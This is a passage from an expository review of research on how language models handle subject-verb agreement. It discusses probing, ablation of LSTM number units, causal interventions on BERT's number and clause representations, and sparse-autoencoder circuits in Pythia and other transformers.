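Chance performance also differs between the two tasks. The human error rate for each verb is the share of ungrammatical sentences in which people missed the violation. Someone who noticed no violations and answered "correct" 70% of the time would miss 70% of them, so 50% is not a neutral baseline for people. For a model that has to prefer one of two verb forms, 50% is a neutral baseline if the test balances singular and plural.

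Chinchilla is also larger than the models that failed, so examples might not be the only reason for its success. But size alone doesn't seem to be enough, because Millière reports that GPT-3, which is larger still, failed to beat chance in the same condition without examples. The examples might prepare the model for nested clauses, which are rare in ordinary text, and so let it use a rule it already has. Or they might reveal a shortcut, such as "the first verb agrees with the second noun". Success on sentences with a different structure from the examples would favour the first explanation.

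Lampinen's result undermines the claim that transformers in general can't handle these sentences, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 could have handled them with the same help. A difference also remains in ordinary use, where a model must handle a nested clause without any examples.

### What the performance defence needs

Someone who thinks a model knows the rule can attribute any of these failures to performance rather than a lack of competence. Psychologists make the same argument about infants and animals, whose poor memory or motor control can hide what they know.

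Saying that a model knows the rule but something interfered is a weak defence unless we can identify what interfered. Otherwise, 70% accuracy could be explained as a rule with some interference and 40% as a rule with more, and no result could count against the rule. Psychologists can attribute people's errors to limited memory, whose effects they can measure in other tasks. People can also usually correct these errors. A reader who slows down will probably see what is wrong with "the key to the cabinets are rusty".

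A human-style memory limit is an unconvincing excuse for a transformer's errors, because a transformer has direct access to every earlier word in a short sentence. Lappin cites Oh and Linzen (2025), who argue that this access is why current models surpass people on most linguistic tasks. Interference is a better excuse. Arehalli and Linzen describe work by Ryu and Lewis (2021), who propose that attention heads can pick up information from the wrong noun when it resembles the subject, much as a human memory search might. Researchers would have to show this inside the model, as Solinsky and Pakhomov try to do for attraction in Pythia-70M.

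Lakretz and colleagues' work on LSTMs comes closest to the kind of account that would support the defence. They identified a limited resource, the few units that carry number over a distance, and predicted which verb would go wrong before anyone ran the test. But they conclude that the LSTM has a mechanism that handles one long-distance subject at a time and does not extend to a second, rather than a general rule and too little memory to apply it.

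People also find two overlapping long-distance dependencies difficult and three nearly impossible, so the researchers allow that the difference between people and models may be one of degree. One way to tell a limited rule from a limited mechanism is to ease the limit and see whether the same knowledge then handles more complex sentences. With a pencil, a person can match each verb with its subject in a sentence with three nested clauses, without learning any more grammar. Example sentences may help Chinchilla in a similar way. For LSTMs, the evidence suggests that the rule itself is limited. Lakretz and colleagues cite experiments in which networks learned from an artificial language with up to five levels of nesting, then failed on sentences with more. Such text contains no human errors to copy, and five levels is already deeper than almost anything people say.

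## Is grammatical number stored in the model, and does the model use it?

Researchers had to look inside an LSTM to trace its trouble with nested clauses to a few units. Better test sentences can expose a shortcut, but some different procedures give the same answers to every sentence, so no test sentence can distinguish those procedures.

One program might store "plural" when it reads "keys" in "the keys to the cabinet are" and keep it until the verb. Another might keep the whole sentence and look for the subject only when it reaches the verb. No agreement test, however large, could tell these programs apart. To find out which procedure a model follows, researchers have to examine its activations and change them.

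### Reading number from an LSTM

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, probed an LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. It has two layers of 650 units, and each layer has a hidden state, a memory cell and three sets of gates, which makes ten sets of activations in all. The method has four steps:

1. Run the LSTM on 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb, and record all ten sets of activations after every word.
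2. Label each recording "singular" or "plural", according to the sentence's main verb.
3. Train a separate classifier, or probe, to predict the label from each of the ten sets.
4. Test the probes on new sentences, keeping those where the LSTM chose the right verb apart from those where it chose the wrong one.

The probes identified the subject's number less accurately when the LSTM went on to choose the wrong verb. Averaged over all the words, the probe on the second layer's memory cell was right 91% of the time when the LSTM chose the right verb and 65% when it didn't. In the first layer, the figures were 76% and 58%.

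To find out when the information about number deteriorated, the researchers trained a separate probe at each word position and tested it at every other position, using sentences with an attractor three words after the subject. When the LSTM chose the right verb, probes trained on the words between the subject and verb worked well at one another's positions, but probes trained at the subject or the verb did not work well at other positions. The network seems to store number in one form at the subject and in another, more stable form afterwards.

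When the LSTM chose wrongly, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below chance. A probe with no information would score about 50%, so a score reliably below that suggests that the activations now contain the attractor's number. Giulianelli and colleagues instead take the low accuracy to mean that the information about the subject's number has gone.

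They then used the probes to correct the LSTM. After the subject, they paused the network, compared each probe's prediction with the right answer and shifted the activations slightly in the direction that reduced the probe's error. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. In "an official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", this lowered the log-probability of the wrong form, "suggest", from −5.70 to −6.44 and hardly changed the probability of any other word. The correction made "suggests" clearly more probable than "suggest", which had been slightly more probable before.

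After the correction, accuracy on Gulordava's English sentences rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and on the nonce versions from 70.7% to 75.6%. The first increase amounts to only three of 41 sentences. The second amounts to about 18 of 369, so it is better evidence. The researchers had to supply the right answer to make the correction, so the LSTM did not become better at finding subjects. But changing the stored number at the subject affected the verb prediction several words later, a first sign that the network uses the number it stores.

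### Information that a model stores but does not use

The probes' accuracy alone could not have shown that the model uses grammatical number. A model could have two activations that both equal 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, and compute its preference for a plural verb as 0 times the first plus 3 times the second. A probe trained on the first activation would always identify the subject's number correctly, yet setting that activation to zero would not change the model's verb preference.

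*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) calls an encoding functional if the model uses it and spurious if it doesn't. A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain information about number, which is necessary for the model to use that information but not sufficient.

BERT contains a real example. Lasri and colleagues could read a noun's number almost perfectly in all 12 layers. They then erased it. If *θ* is the vector of weights that a linear probe gives to the activations *r*, this operation removes everything the probe relies on:

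r′ = r − [(θ · r) / (θ · θ)] θ

A new probe may still find number in what is left, so the researchers repeated the operation until no linear probe succeeded. Erasing number at the subject reduced BERT's accuracy on Wikipedia agreement sentences only in the first eight layers. In the later layers, number was still present at the subject, but BERT's predictions no longer depended on it. At the position of the hidden verb, erasing number reduced accuracy only in the last few layers, after the information had moved there from the subject.

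A powerful probe can also work out the answer itself. If the activations merely preserved the sentence's words and their order, a large enough classifier could learn to find the subject from them, and its success would reflect what it had learned rather than what the model had computed. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on nonsense labels as a control. A probe that learns those labels equally well is too powerful for its accuracy to be strong evidence about the model. Many researchers use linear probes to limit what the probe itself can learn, as in the studies of grammaticality described earlier.

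### Removing units one at a time

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied the same LSTM without relying on probes. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn (ablation) and measured agreement again. Only two units had a large and consistent effect on the hardest sentences. Ablating unit 776 harmed agreement with plural subjects, and ablating unit 988 harmed agreement with singular ones. The table shows percentages correct, with a dash where the loss was under 10%.

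| Sentence type | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets / the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
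| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

The largest loss in the table is 44 points, for plural subjects followed by a singular attractor. General damage to the network is an unlikely explanation, because removing each unit left agreement with the other grammatical number almost intact.

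An LSTM updates a unit's memory cell *C* at each word by this rule, where *f* is the forget gate, *i* the input gate and *C̃* the new information:

C(now) = f × C(before) + i × C̃

In the singular unit, the input gate opens at a singular subject, and the cell stores a negative value, say −1.5. Over the following words, *f* stays close to 1 and *i* close to 0. If *f* is 0.98, *i* is 0.02 and the attractor's candidate value is 1, the cell moves only to 0.98 × (−1.5) + 0.02 × 1 = −1.45. (These values are invented.) The attractor barely changes the cell, so the unit still stores the subject's number when the network predicts the verb.

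Something in the network has to close the input gate at "cars" and not at "boy". Lakretz and colleagues looked for syntax units, whose activity could be used to predict how many phrases were open at each word. One of these, unit 1150, becomes more active between the subject and its verb and drops right after the verb, even if a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its exceptionally strong connections to the two number units push their forget gates open and their input gates shut. Sentence structure therefore seems to determine how long the network keeps a number. This is better evidence for the subject rule than the number units alone, because a model could store the wrong noun's number just as securely. Removing the syntax units together harmed agreement across an intervening noun. But removing unit 1150 alone did not have the large and consistent effect of removing either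 number unit, so its specific role is inferred from its activity and connections.

Ablating one unit at a time can miss units that matter, because removing one may have no effect when others carry the same information. In the first row of the table, no single unit mattered for "the boys greet", but the network must get the number from somewhere. Lakretz and colleagues found ten more units that simply carry the number of the last noun. Removing all ten harmed agreement in easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten units did.

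The two groups of units also suggest how some errors arise. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units were almost always right even when the network chose the wrong verb, so the last-noun units may have outweighed them. Anyone defending a model's errors as lapses in performance would need to identify specific interference of this kind, but the researchers left a proper test for later. The accuracy of the long-range units also does not fit easily with Giulianelli and colleagues' finding that, in the same network, the record of the subject's number was often poor from the subject onwards. The sentences may explain the difference, since Giulianelli's came from Wikipedia, where subjects can be hard to identify, while Lakretz's used 20 ordinary nouns in fixed templates.

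### Reversing the stored number

Transformers spread information over many units, so researchers usually change a direction in the space of activations instead of a single unit. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe to tell singular from plural subjects, took its weight vector as a direction, erased that direction and trained another probe. Repeating this gave them up to eight directions, *b*₁ to *b*₈, at right angles to one another. If *λ* is the activation vector's coordinate along each direction, the intervention is:

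new h = h − α (λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + ... + λ₈b₈)

If an activation vector is (3, 4) and its first coordinate stands for grammatical number, *α* = 1 changes it to (0, 4), which erases the number information. With *α* = 2 it becomes (−3, 4), the mirror image of the original. With *α* = 5 it becomes (−12, 4), whose first coordinate is on the opposite side of zero and four times as far from it as the original.

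The size of the drop in accuracy helps show what changing the activations did. If the change only removed the subject's number, BERT would have to guess and would score about 50%. If it made BERT treat the subject as having the opposite number, BERT would choose the wrong verb nearly every time.

Hao and Linzen hid "is" or "are" in sentences with a relative clause, such as "the author that the teachers admire is happy". BERT chose the correct verb in 91.7% of them. When Hao and Linzen reversed number at every word in layer 8, with *α* = 5, accuracy fell to 15.4%. Reversing it only at the subject in that layer lowered accuracy to 57.5%.

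Changing every word reverses the attractor's number along with the subject's, so a model that chose its verb to match any noun would respond in the same way. Sentences where only the subject shows its number provide better evidence. In the embedding layer and the first six layers, changing the subject's activations alone brought accuracy close to zero, so BERT was getting the number from the subject and not from "teachers".

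Other sentences contained a second clue to the subject's number, such as "admires" in "the author that admires the teachers is happy". Changing the subject had no effect on these sentences, either alone or together with "admires". BERT had apparently spread the information about number over several positions. Lasri and colleagues found something similar by blocking attention. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when they stopped the verb's position from attending directly to the subject, and by up to 40 when they stopped every position from doing so. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words.

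Hao and Linzen repeated the experiment on 25 versions of BERT with different random starting weights and got similar results. To check for side effects, they also applied the intervention to words other than nouns and verbs, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. Changing eight random directions instead multiplied BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 52.8 on average. They conclude that a linear encoding of number determines BERT's choice of verb, at least in these templates. In natural text, familiar word pairings and the wider context might also affect the choice.

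*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tries a similar reversal in models with up to 32 billion parameters. It finds a single axis for number in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 and reflects the activations across it. It also does this while a model generates text freely, but only where "is", "are", "was" and "were" together have enough probability for agreement to matter.

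### Moving the verb into another clause

To store the right number for a verb, a model must find the noun that the verb agrees with. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, tested this by changing how BERT represents the structure of a sentence without changing how it represents number. In "the skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" is outside the relative clause and agrees with "skater". If BERT represented the verb as inside the clause, it should make the verb agree with "officers".

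The researchers trained linear classifiers to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They used only past-tense training sentences, so that the verbs would not reveal number. To stop the classifiers from simply recognising particular words, they included sentences like "my cousin liked the book and hated movies", in which "liked the book" is not in a relative clause. The classifiers gave eight directions. At the hidden verb, the researchers replaced each coordinate *λ* along these directions with 4|*λ*| to represent "inside" or −4|*λ*| to represent "outside", then let BERT finish its computation.

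Like Arehalli and Linzen, they measured the wrong form's share of the two forms' combined probability, which was 8% before the intervention. Representing the verb as inside the clause raised this share by up to 14 points, with the largest effect in layer 7. Representing it as outside lowered the share by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but there was little room for improvement. On sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the share fell by as much as 16 points. Some of that drop could come from any disturbance, since sentences chosen for BERT's errors have more room to get better than worse.

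Three results support the researchers' interpretation. The intervention had no significant effect when the two nouns matched in number or when there was no relative clause, as the grammar predicts. Changing ten sets of random directions instead did not produce the same pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also had an effect on other types, though a weaker one, so BERT's representation of these clauses is partly shared across types.

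The effect is modest. Even at its largest, it would give the wrong form only about 22% of the probability, so either BERT was also using other information or the intervention changed only part of what BERT represents about clauses. Only the middle layers responded as predicted, although probes could identify relative clauses in every layer. Still, this experiment tests the subject rule more directly than the others, because the verb should switch to agreeing with the other noun only if the model uses clause boundaries to choose between the two.

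### What each kind of experiment can establish

The methods are listed here from weakest to strongest as evidence that a model follows the rule internally.

| Method | What a clear positive result establishes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement test | The model chooses the right form on the tested items | Different procedures give the same answers |
| Probe | The activations contain the subject's number | The probe works out the number itself, or finds a copy that the model ignores |
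| Ablation or erasure | The model needs that unit or information in the tested sentences | Damage to something else lowers the score, or a second copy hides the loss |
| Reversing number at the subject | The model treats the changed activations as the other number when it chooses the verb | The new activations are unlike any that real sentences produce |
| Changing clause membership | The model uses sentence structure to choose which noun the verb agrees with | The same, and a small effect leaves most of the behaviour unexplained |

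A strong method used carelessly can give weaker evidence than a simple method with good controls, so several recent studies have tested the interventions themselves.

### Does the intervention change only number?

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues score interventions on completeness, which is how fully they change the targeted property, and selectivity, which is how little they change anything else. They tested interventions meant to change how BERT represents the subject's number without changing how it represents the number of a later noun. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", a good intervention makes BERT represent "boy" as plural and leaves its representation of "keys" alone. If the intervention changes both, nobody can tell which noun the verb agreed with.

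They trained separate probes to judge the result, on text where the two nouns' numbers were unrelated, and combined the scores like this:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention that scores 0.95 for completeness and 0.40 for selectivity has a reliability of 0.56. Doing nothing is perfectly selective but scores 0.

No method was reliable in every layer. Methods that reverse a property were much more reliable than methods that erase it, which is a reason to give more weight to Hao and Linzen's reversals than to drops in accuracy after erasure. The more reliable methods also changed BERT's choice of verb more, so a small effect like the one Ravfogel and colleagues found might partly reflect a weak intervention.

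*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a newer method with perfect completeness on agreement tests in Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M. The method was also more reliable than older ones, including Ravfogel's, on every agreement set except the one that tested reflexive pronouns. But these results are also measured with probes. Perfect completeness means that a probe now detects the opposite number, and the probe may not detect the same information that the model uses.

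### Activations that no sentence would produce

An intervention can also push a model into a state that ordinary text never causes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. Suppose that a model's natural activations all lie within a distance of 1 from the centre, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are two of them. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each coordinate is normal by itself.

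Grant and colleagues found such departures with all three common types of intervention they tested. Many are harmless because they don't affect what the later layers compute. But the team also built small networks in which the altered activations triggered a pathway that normal inputs never trigger, and the networks still produced the predicted output. Such an experiment would appear to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in the network's ordinary behaviour. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty for unnatural activations when searching for the directions to change. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty did not make the intervention less accurate.

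The BERT results could be artificial, because Hao and Linzen's largest effects came from multiplying the number coordinates by −4, and Ravfogel and colleagues also enlarged the coordinates they changed fourfold. Hao and Linzen report that weaker settings gave the same pattern with smaller effects, which makes a purely artificial result less likely.

Solinsky and Pakhomov found a related problem in Pythia-70M. Raising one feature, a direction in the activations, at the last word of phrases like "the dogs that the cat sees" strongly promoted plural verbs. Without intervention, however, the feature's value followed the noun inside the clause, "cat", and the model didn't use it to make the next verb agree with "dogs". Because an intervention can produce an effect that a feature doesn't normally have, they also require the feature's value to differ clearly between singular and plural subjects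 without intervention.

### How much freedom should the search have?

Instead of multiplying a coordinate, researchers can copy its value from a real sentence. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, ran four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters on pairs like "the man near the cabinet" and "the men near the cabinet". With *b* as the activations for the first, *s* as those for the second and *a* as a direction of length 1, they computed:

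new b = b + (s · a − b · a) a

The result has exactly the value along *a* that the plural sentence produced, so that value is not exaggerated. The combination may still be unnatural, as the circle example shows.

An algorithm finds the direction by adjusting *a* until the swap changes the verb, rather than by training a probe, so it could find a direction that forces the desired output but has nothing to do with agreement. To check for this, Boguraev and colleagues applied their directions to unrelated word pairs, such as "dog" and "run" after the same phrases, and to other constructions. The directions affected agreement significantly more than these controls, even in languages other than the one they were learned from. The swap worked at the subject in early layers but only near the verb in later ones, much as in BERT. However, the subject is always the first noun in their template, so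 the model may be making the verb agree with the first noun rather than with the subject.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any neural network to any algorithm. Without a limit on the mapping, such as restricting the search to one direction, one could "find" the subject rule in a model that makes verbs agree with the nearest noun. The evidence therefore depends on an assumption about how models encode information, usually that they encode it along straight directions.

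Researchers disagree about whether that assumption is too loose or too strict. Small recurrent networks sometimes store information non-linearly, but according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has found a clear case of a large pretrained language model doing this with a variable that affects its behaviour. The assumption has worked well for number. However, Hao and Linzen point out that when a linear search finds nothing, the model may still be using information that the search could not detect.

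## Is there one agreement mechanism or many?

Most of the interventions described so far tested one or two types of sentence, but the subject rule is much more general. It covers "the dogs bark", "the dogs near the car bark" and "the dogs that the boy likes bark", and it applies even to nouns a speaker has just learned. If a model uses the same internal components to choose the verb in all these cases, it seems natural to say that it has a rule. If it uses different components for each, it may only have a collection of special cases that happen to give the same answers as the rule.

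A shared mechanism would also explain how models handle agreement with invented nouns like "wugs". Once a model has learned that the noun is plural, the mechanism can supply the right form of any verb.

### One neuron at a time

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, ran the first systematic test of this in transformers. They started by measuring how strongly a model responds to the subject's number. Suppose that "laugh" is 0.02 times as probable as "laughs" after "the author" and 100 times as probable after "the authors" (invented figures). The total effect of changing the noun is the relative change in this ratio:

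total effect = 100/0.02 − 1 = 4,999

In GPT-2, the average for simple sentences like this was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the size of the model.

To measure one neuron's share of the effect, the researchers kept "the author" in the sentence but gave the neuron the value it has after "the authors". If this change raises the ratio from 0.02 to 0.03, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.03/0.02 − 1 = 0.5. A neuron that isn't involved in agreement has an indirect effect of about zero.

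They measured these effects in six constructions. In two, the subject comes right before its verb, as in "the athlete confuses" and the relative clause of "the friend that the lawyers like". The other four separate the subject from its verb with one adverb, two adverbs, a prepositional phrase or an object relative clause.

In GPT-2, the effects of the strongest neurons kept growing towards the last layers when the subject was next to the verb. When something came between them, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to almost nothing. A single adverb, as in "the kids gently admire", was enough to produce the second pattern. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms, one of which works only when the subject and verb are adjacent.

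Grammars treat "the kids admire" and "the kids gently admire" as the same kind of agreement, but there is a practical reason for a transformer to process them differently. When the subject comes immediately before the verb, its number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. When a word like "gently" comes between them, attention has to move the number to that position.

Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, but XLNet, which learns to predict words in many orders, had a single pattern for all six constructions. The researchers suspect that predicting words in varied orders kept XLNet from developing a special mechanism for adjacent words.

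The researchers also checked whether the constructions used the same neurons, by comparing the strongest 5% in each layer. In one late layer of GPT-2 Medium, constructions that a linguist would call similar shared more neurons. In Transformer-XL, the overlap depended more on whether the attractor was singular or plural than on the kind of phrase it was in. XLNet shared fewer neurons between constructions than the other two models, despite its single pattern across layers, so two constructions can use the same layers without using the same neurons. These comparisons come from the layer in each model that best matched the researchers' expectations, so they show the most favourable case.

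### Features instead of neurons

Single neurons are awkward to interpret because many respond to unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov mention one in an image classifier that responds to both lipstick and wild boars. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to break activations down into more meaningful parts. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector *x* from a few of them:

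x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + ... + b

Each *v* is the direction of a feature, each *f* is its strength in *x*, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. The vector for "dogs" might be 3 times a feature that researchers later label "plural noun" plus 2 times one they label "animal", with thousands of other features unused.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for agreement circuits in Pythia-70M. Fewer than 100 features and leftover error terms explained most of the model's preference for the correct verb, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained only half. These counts exclude the earliest layers, which mostly deal with particular words and so wouldn't be expected to carry over to sentences with new words.

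For sentences like "the athlete that the managers like does", they found two pathways. In one, features that detect the main subject's number directly promote matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the start of a phrase or clause help carry information about that number to the end of the clause. Much of this circuit also handled prepositional phrases, but it overlapped less with the circuits for simple sentences and for verbs inside a relative clause. Finlayson and colleagues had found the same division between subjects next to their verbs and subjects separated from them.

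### Following a plural subject to its verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov traced these pathways in much more detail. They trained their own autoencoders on Pythia-70M and used three of the sentence sets from Marks and colleagues, plus 200 pairs of longer sentences. The two sentences in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

Besides looking for features whose values differed clearly between the singular and plural sentences, they swapped each feature's value between the two and measured how far this moved the model's preference for singular or plural verbs:

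strength = (preference after the swap − original preference) / (preference in the other sentence − original preference)

A strength of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it had as much effect as changing the noun itself. The researchers kept features with a strength above 0.2. They needed a causal test because autoencoders find patterns even in a model that has learned nothing. Theirs reconstructed the activations of an untrained Pythia-70M, with random weights, about as well as those of the trained model.

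A plural noun's signal starts in its embedding, before any layer has processed it. Pythia-70M has several plural features there, for different kinds of nouns. One is strongest for objects such as "lamps" and "trucks", another for people and organisations such as "farmers" and "firms", and a third for words to do with art, learning and religion, such as "poems" and "saints". The first layer turns these into further plural-noun features. The same noun features appeared across the different constructions, so the paths to the verb share a starting point. From there, the number can take three routes:

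| Route | Example | How the number reaches the verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0-hop | The dog that the **women** → see | The subject is the latest word, so its number is already in place |
| 1-hop | The **dogs** that the woman sees → are | Attention copies the number from "dogs" straight to "sees", where the model predicts the next verb |
| 2-hop | The **dogs** that the woman sees → are | Attention copies the number from "dogs" to "that", and a later layer copies it from "that" to "sees" |

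The 1-hop and 2-hop routes operate in the same sentences. The researchers found no 3-hop route, and the middle stop in the 2-hop route was always the word right after the subject. Even in the 11-token sentences, all the important features were on the subject, the word after it or the last word. A longer sentence therefore doesn't need more hops, which fits the earlier finding that distance alone has little effect on accuracy.

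On the 1-hop route, a plural subject activates a feature in the last layer that promotes plural verbs. On the 2-hop route, a feature at the word after the subject is active for singular subjects and blocks a later feature that promotes plural verbs. A plural subject suppresses the blocking feature, so the later feature can activate.

### Plural as the marked value

In linguistics, a marked value is signalled explicitly, like the plural in "dogs", while the unmarked value is the default when there is no signal, like the singular in "dog". Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that Pythia-70M treats number similarly. In three of the four sentence sets, they found noun features that were high for plurals but none that were high for singulars. At the output, a feature that favours singular verbs is active by default, and a plural subject mainly suppresses it.

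They then searched the embeddings of two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the strength of the leading plural feature in each model. "To singular" means lowering the feature on a plural subject, and "to plural" means raising it on a singular one.

| Sentence type | Pythia-70M, to singular / to plural | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a prepositional phrase | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
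| Across a relative clause | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.46 / 0.69 |
| Inside a relative clause | 0.74 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 0.37 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

Removing the plural signal works better than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, as one would expect if plural is the marked value. Removing one plural feature from a plural noun weakens its signal, while a singular noun given one plural feature still lacks the others. In Llama, however, adding the signal works better in every row. The finding that nearly all number features are active for plurals did carry over to both larger models, with only one exception, a singular feature in Llama.

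The larger models also had fewer features for number than Pythia-70M, which had seven or eight, and each had one dominant feature that worked in all three sentence types. This could mean that larger models represent number in a more unified way, but an autoencoder can also split one feature into several near-copies, and the researchers suspect theirs did. They looked only at embeddings in the larger models, so they can't tell whether Gemma or Llama uses the 0-hop, 1-hop and 2-hop routes.

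Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 preferred the correct verb more strongly after plural subjects than after singular ones in every construction. They thought this might be because plural verbs are the default. But a general preference for the more common plain form, such as "walk", would produce the same result, even if nouns are singular by default.

### Two routes in conflict

The routes can also interfere with each other. After "the lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular to agree with "minister". The 0-hop route promotes a singular verb, but the 2-hop route copies a plural signal from "lawyers" onto every word of the relative clause, including "minister", where it promotes a plural verb.

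When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed this plural signal at "minister", much of the interference disappeared. Their account also explains why a plural noun outside the clause interferes more than a singular one. The 2-hop route mainly sends a plural signal, so the singular "lawyer" interferes less in "the lawyer that the ministers".

This is the kind of evidence the performance defence requires, because the researchers identified the source of the interference and removed it. But the evidence covers only one kind of attraction, in which a noun outside a relative clause affects the verb inside it. The researchers didn't trace the source of the more familiar error in "the key to the cabinets are".

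The mechanism also seems less precise than the subject rule, under which the grammatical number of "lawyers" should affect only the main clause's verb. Pythia-70M makes that number available throughout the relative clause, so another signal has to outweigh it at the verb inside that clause.

### How does attention find the subject?

To use the 1-hop route, the model has to copy number from the subject and not from another noun. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier word, and copies most from the words whose keys match the query well. Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find a "subject" feature in both the query and the subject's key, which would make them match.

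The researchers studied one attention head that carries a large part of the number signal, removing each of 1,024 autoencoder features from its query in turn. About 11.0% of the removals weakened the connection between the plural subject and the plural-verb feature by more than half. Removing random directions did the same 11.6% of the time, so the autoencoder's features were no better than chance, and the researchers gave up this part of the analysis.

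The most important gap for the subject rule is how the model picks a noun, since the study shows only how it passes on the noun's number afterward. Both "the dogs near the car" and "the dogs that the woman" end in a noun, so the 0-hop route could supply the number of "car" in the first. To make the verb agree with "dogs", the model must give that signal less weight after "near the" than after "that the". The sentence pairs couldn't show how it does this, because they changed only the number of the subject.

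### A single channel in Pythia-1B

Pythia-1B, a larger model from the same family, depends mainly on one route for agreement. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found that 18 neurons and one attention head capture this route, whereas Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons. Arora and colleagues (2026) had already shown that circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of autoencoder features.

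Yao and colleagues tested whether components were necessary, meaning that replacing their activations with their average removes the preference for the correct verb, and whether they were sufficient, meaning that copying their activations from the plural sentence into the singular one switches the preference. They found the circuit using sentences like "the key to the cabinet", and it also worked in simple sentences, sentences with subject and object relative clauses, and ordinary Wikipedia text. Grammatical number passes through the attention head along a single dimension.

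This is strong evidence that different constructions share a channel, although the subject is again the first noun in every template sentence. The Wikipedia sentences are more varied.

The study also shows that a model's mechanism can change without much change in its behaviour. After about 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B relied on two attention heads and got both versions of a sentence pair right 99.0% of the time. By the end of training, it relied on a single different head and got both right 94.8% of the time. The remaining errors were in sentences with attractors, so the smaller circuit handled attractors no better.

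### Do other kinds of agreement use the same units?

In English, verbs agree with their subjects, determiners agree with nouns ("these books", not "this books"), and reflexive pronouns agree with the nouns they refer to ("the girls saw themselves"). A model might use a separate mechanism for each type of agreement or a more general one.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) compared all 67 sentence types in BLiMP across seven models with 1.5 billion to 7.2 billion parameters. Its method comes from brain imaging, where researchers find the regions that respond to faces by comparing responses to faces with responses to other objects. For each sentence type, the study picked the 1% of units whose activity at the end of the sentence differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical versions.

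Units were compared both within and between sentence types. Within a type, the choice of units was stable. When the sentences of one type were split into two halves, the halves shared between 63% and 95% of their units, whereas two random sets of this size would share about 1%.

| Sentence types compared | Average share of units in common |
|---|---|
| Two tests of determiner-noun agreement | 68.9% |
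| Two tests of subject-verb agreement | 40.3% |
| Two tests of reflexive pronouns | 23.1% |
| Tests of two different kinds of agreement | 15.3% to 23.2% |
| A test of agreement and a test of something else | 5.7% to 8.2% |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category inside these models. No unit responded to all 67 types, so they found no sign of a general "grammar" unit.

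One of their controls makes the overlap look less specific to grammar. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with words that made the meaning odd but kept the sentence grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%, nearly as much as the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any word that doesn't fit.

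Setting a sentence type's units to zero lowered accuracy on that type by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The loss varied widely between models. It was 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral but only 0.8 in DeepSeek, which is less than the average for random units.

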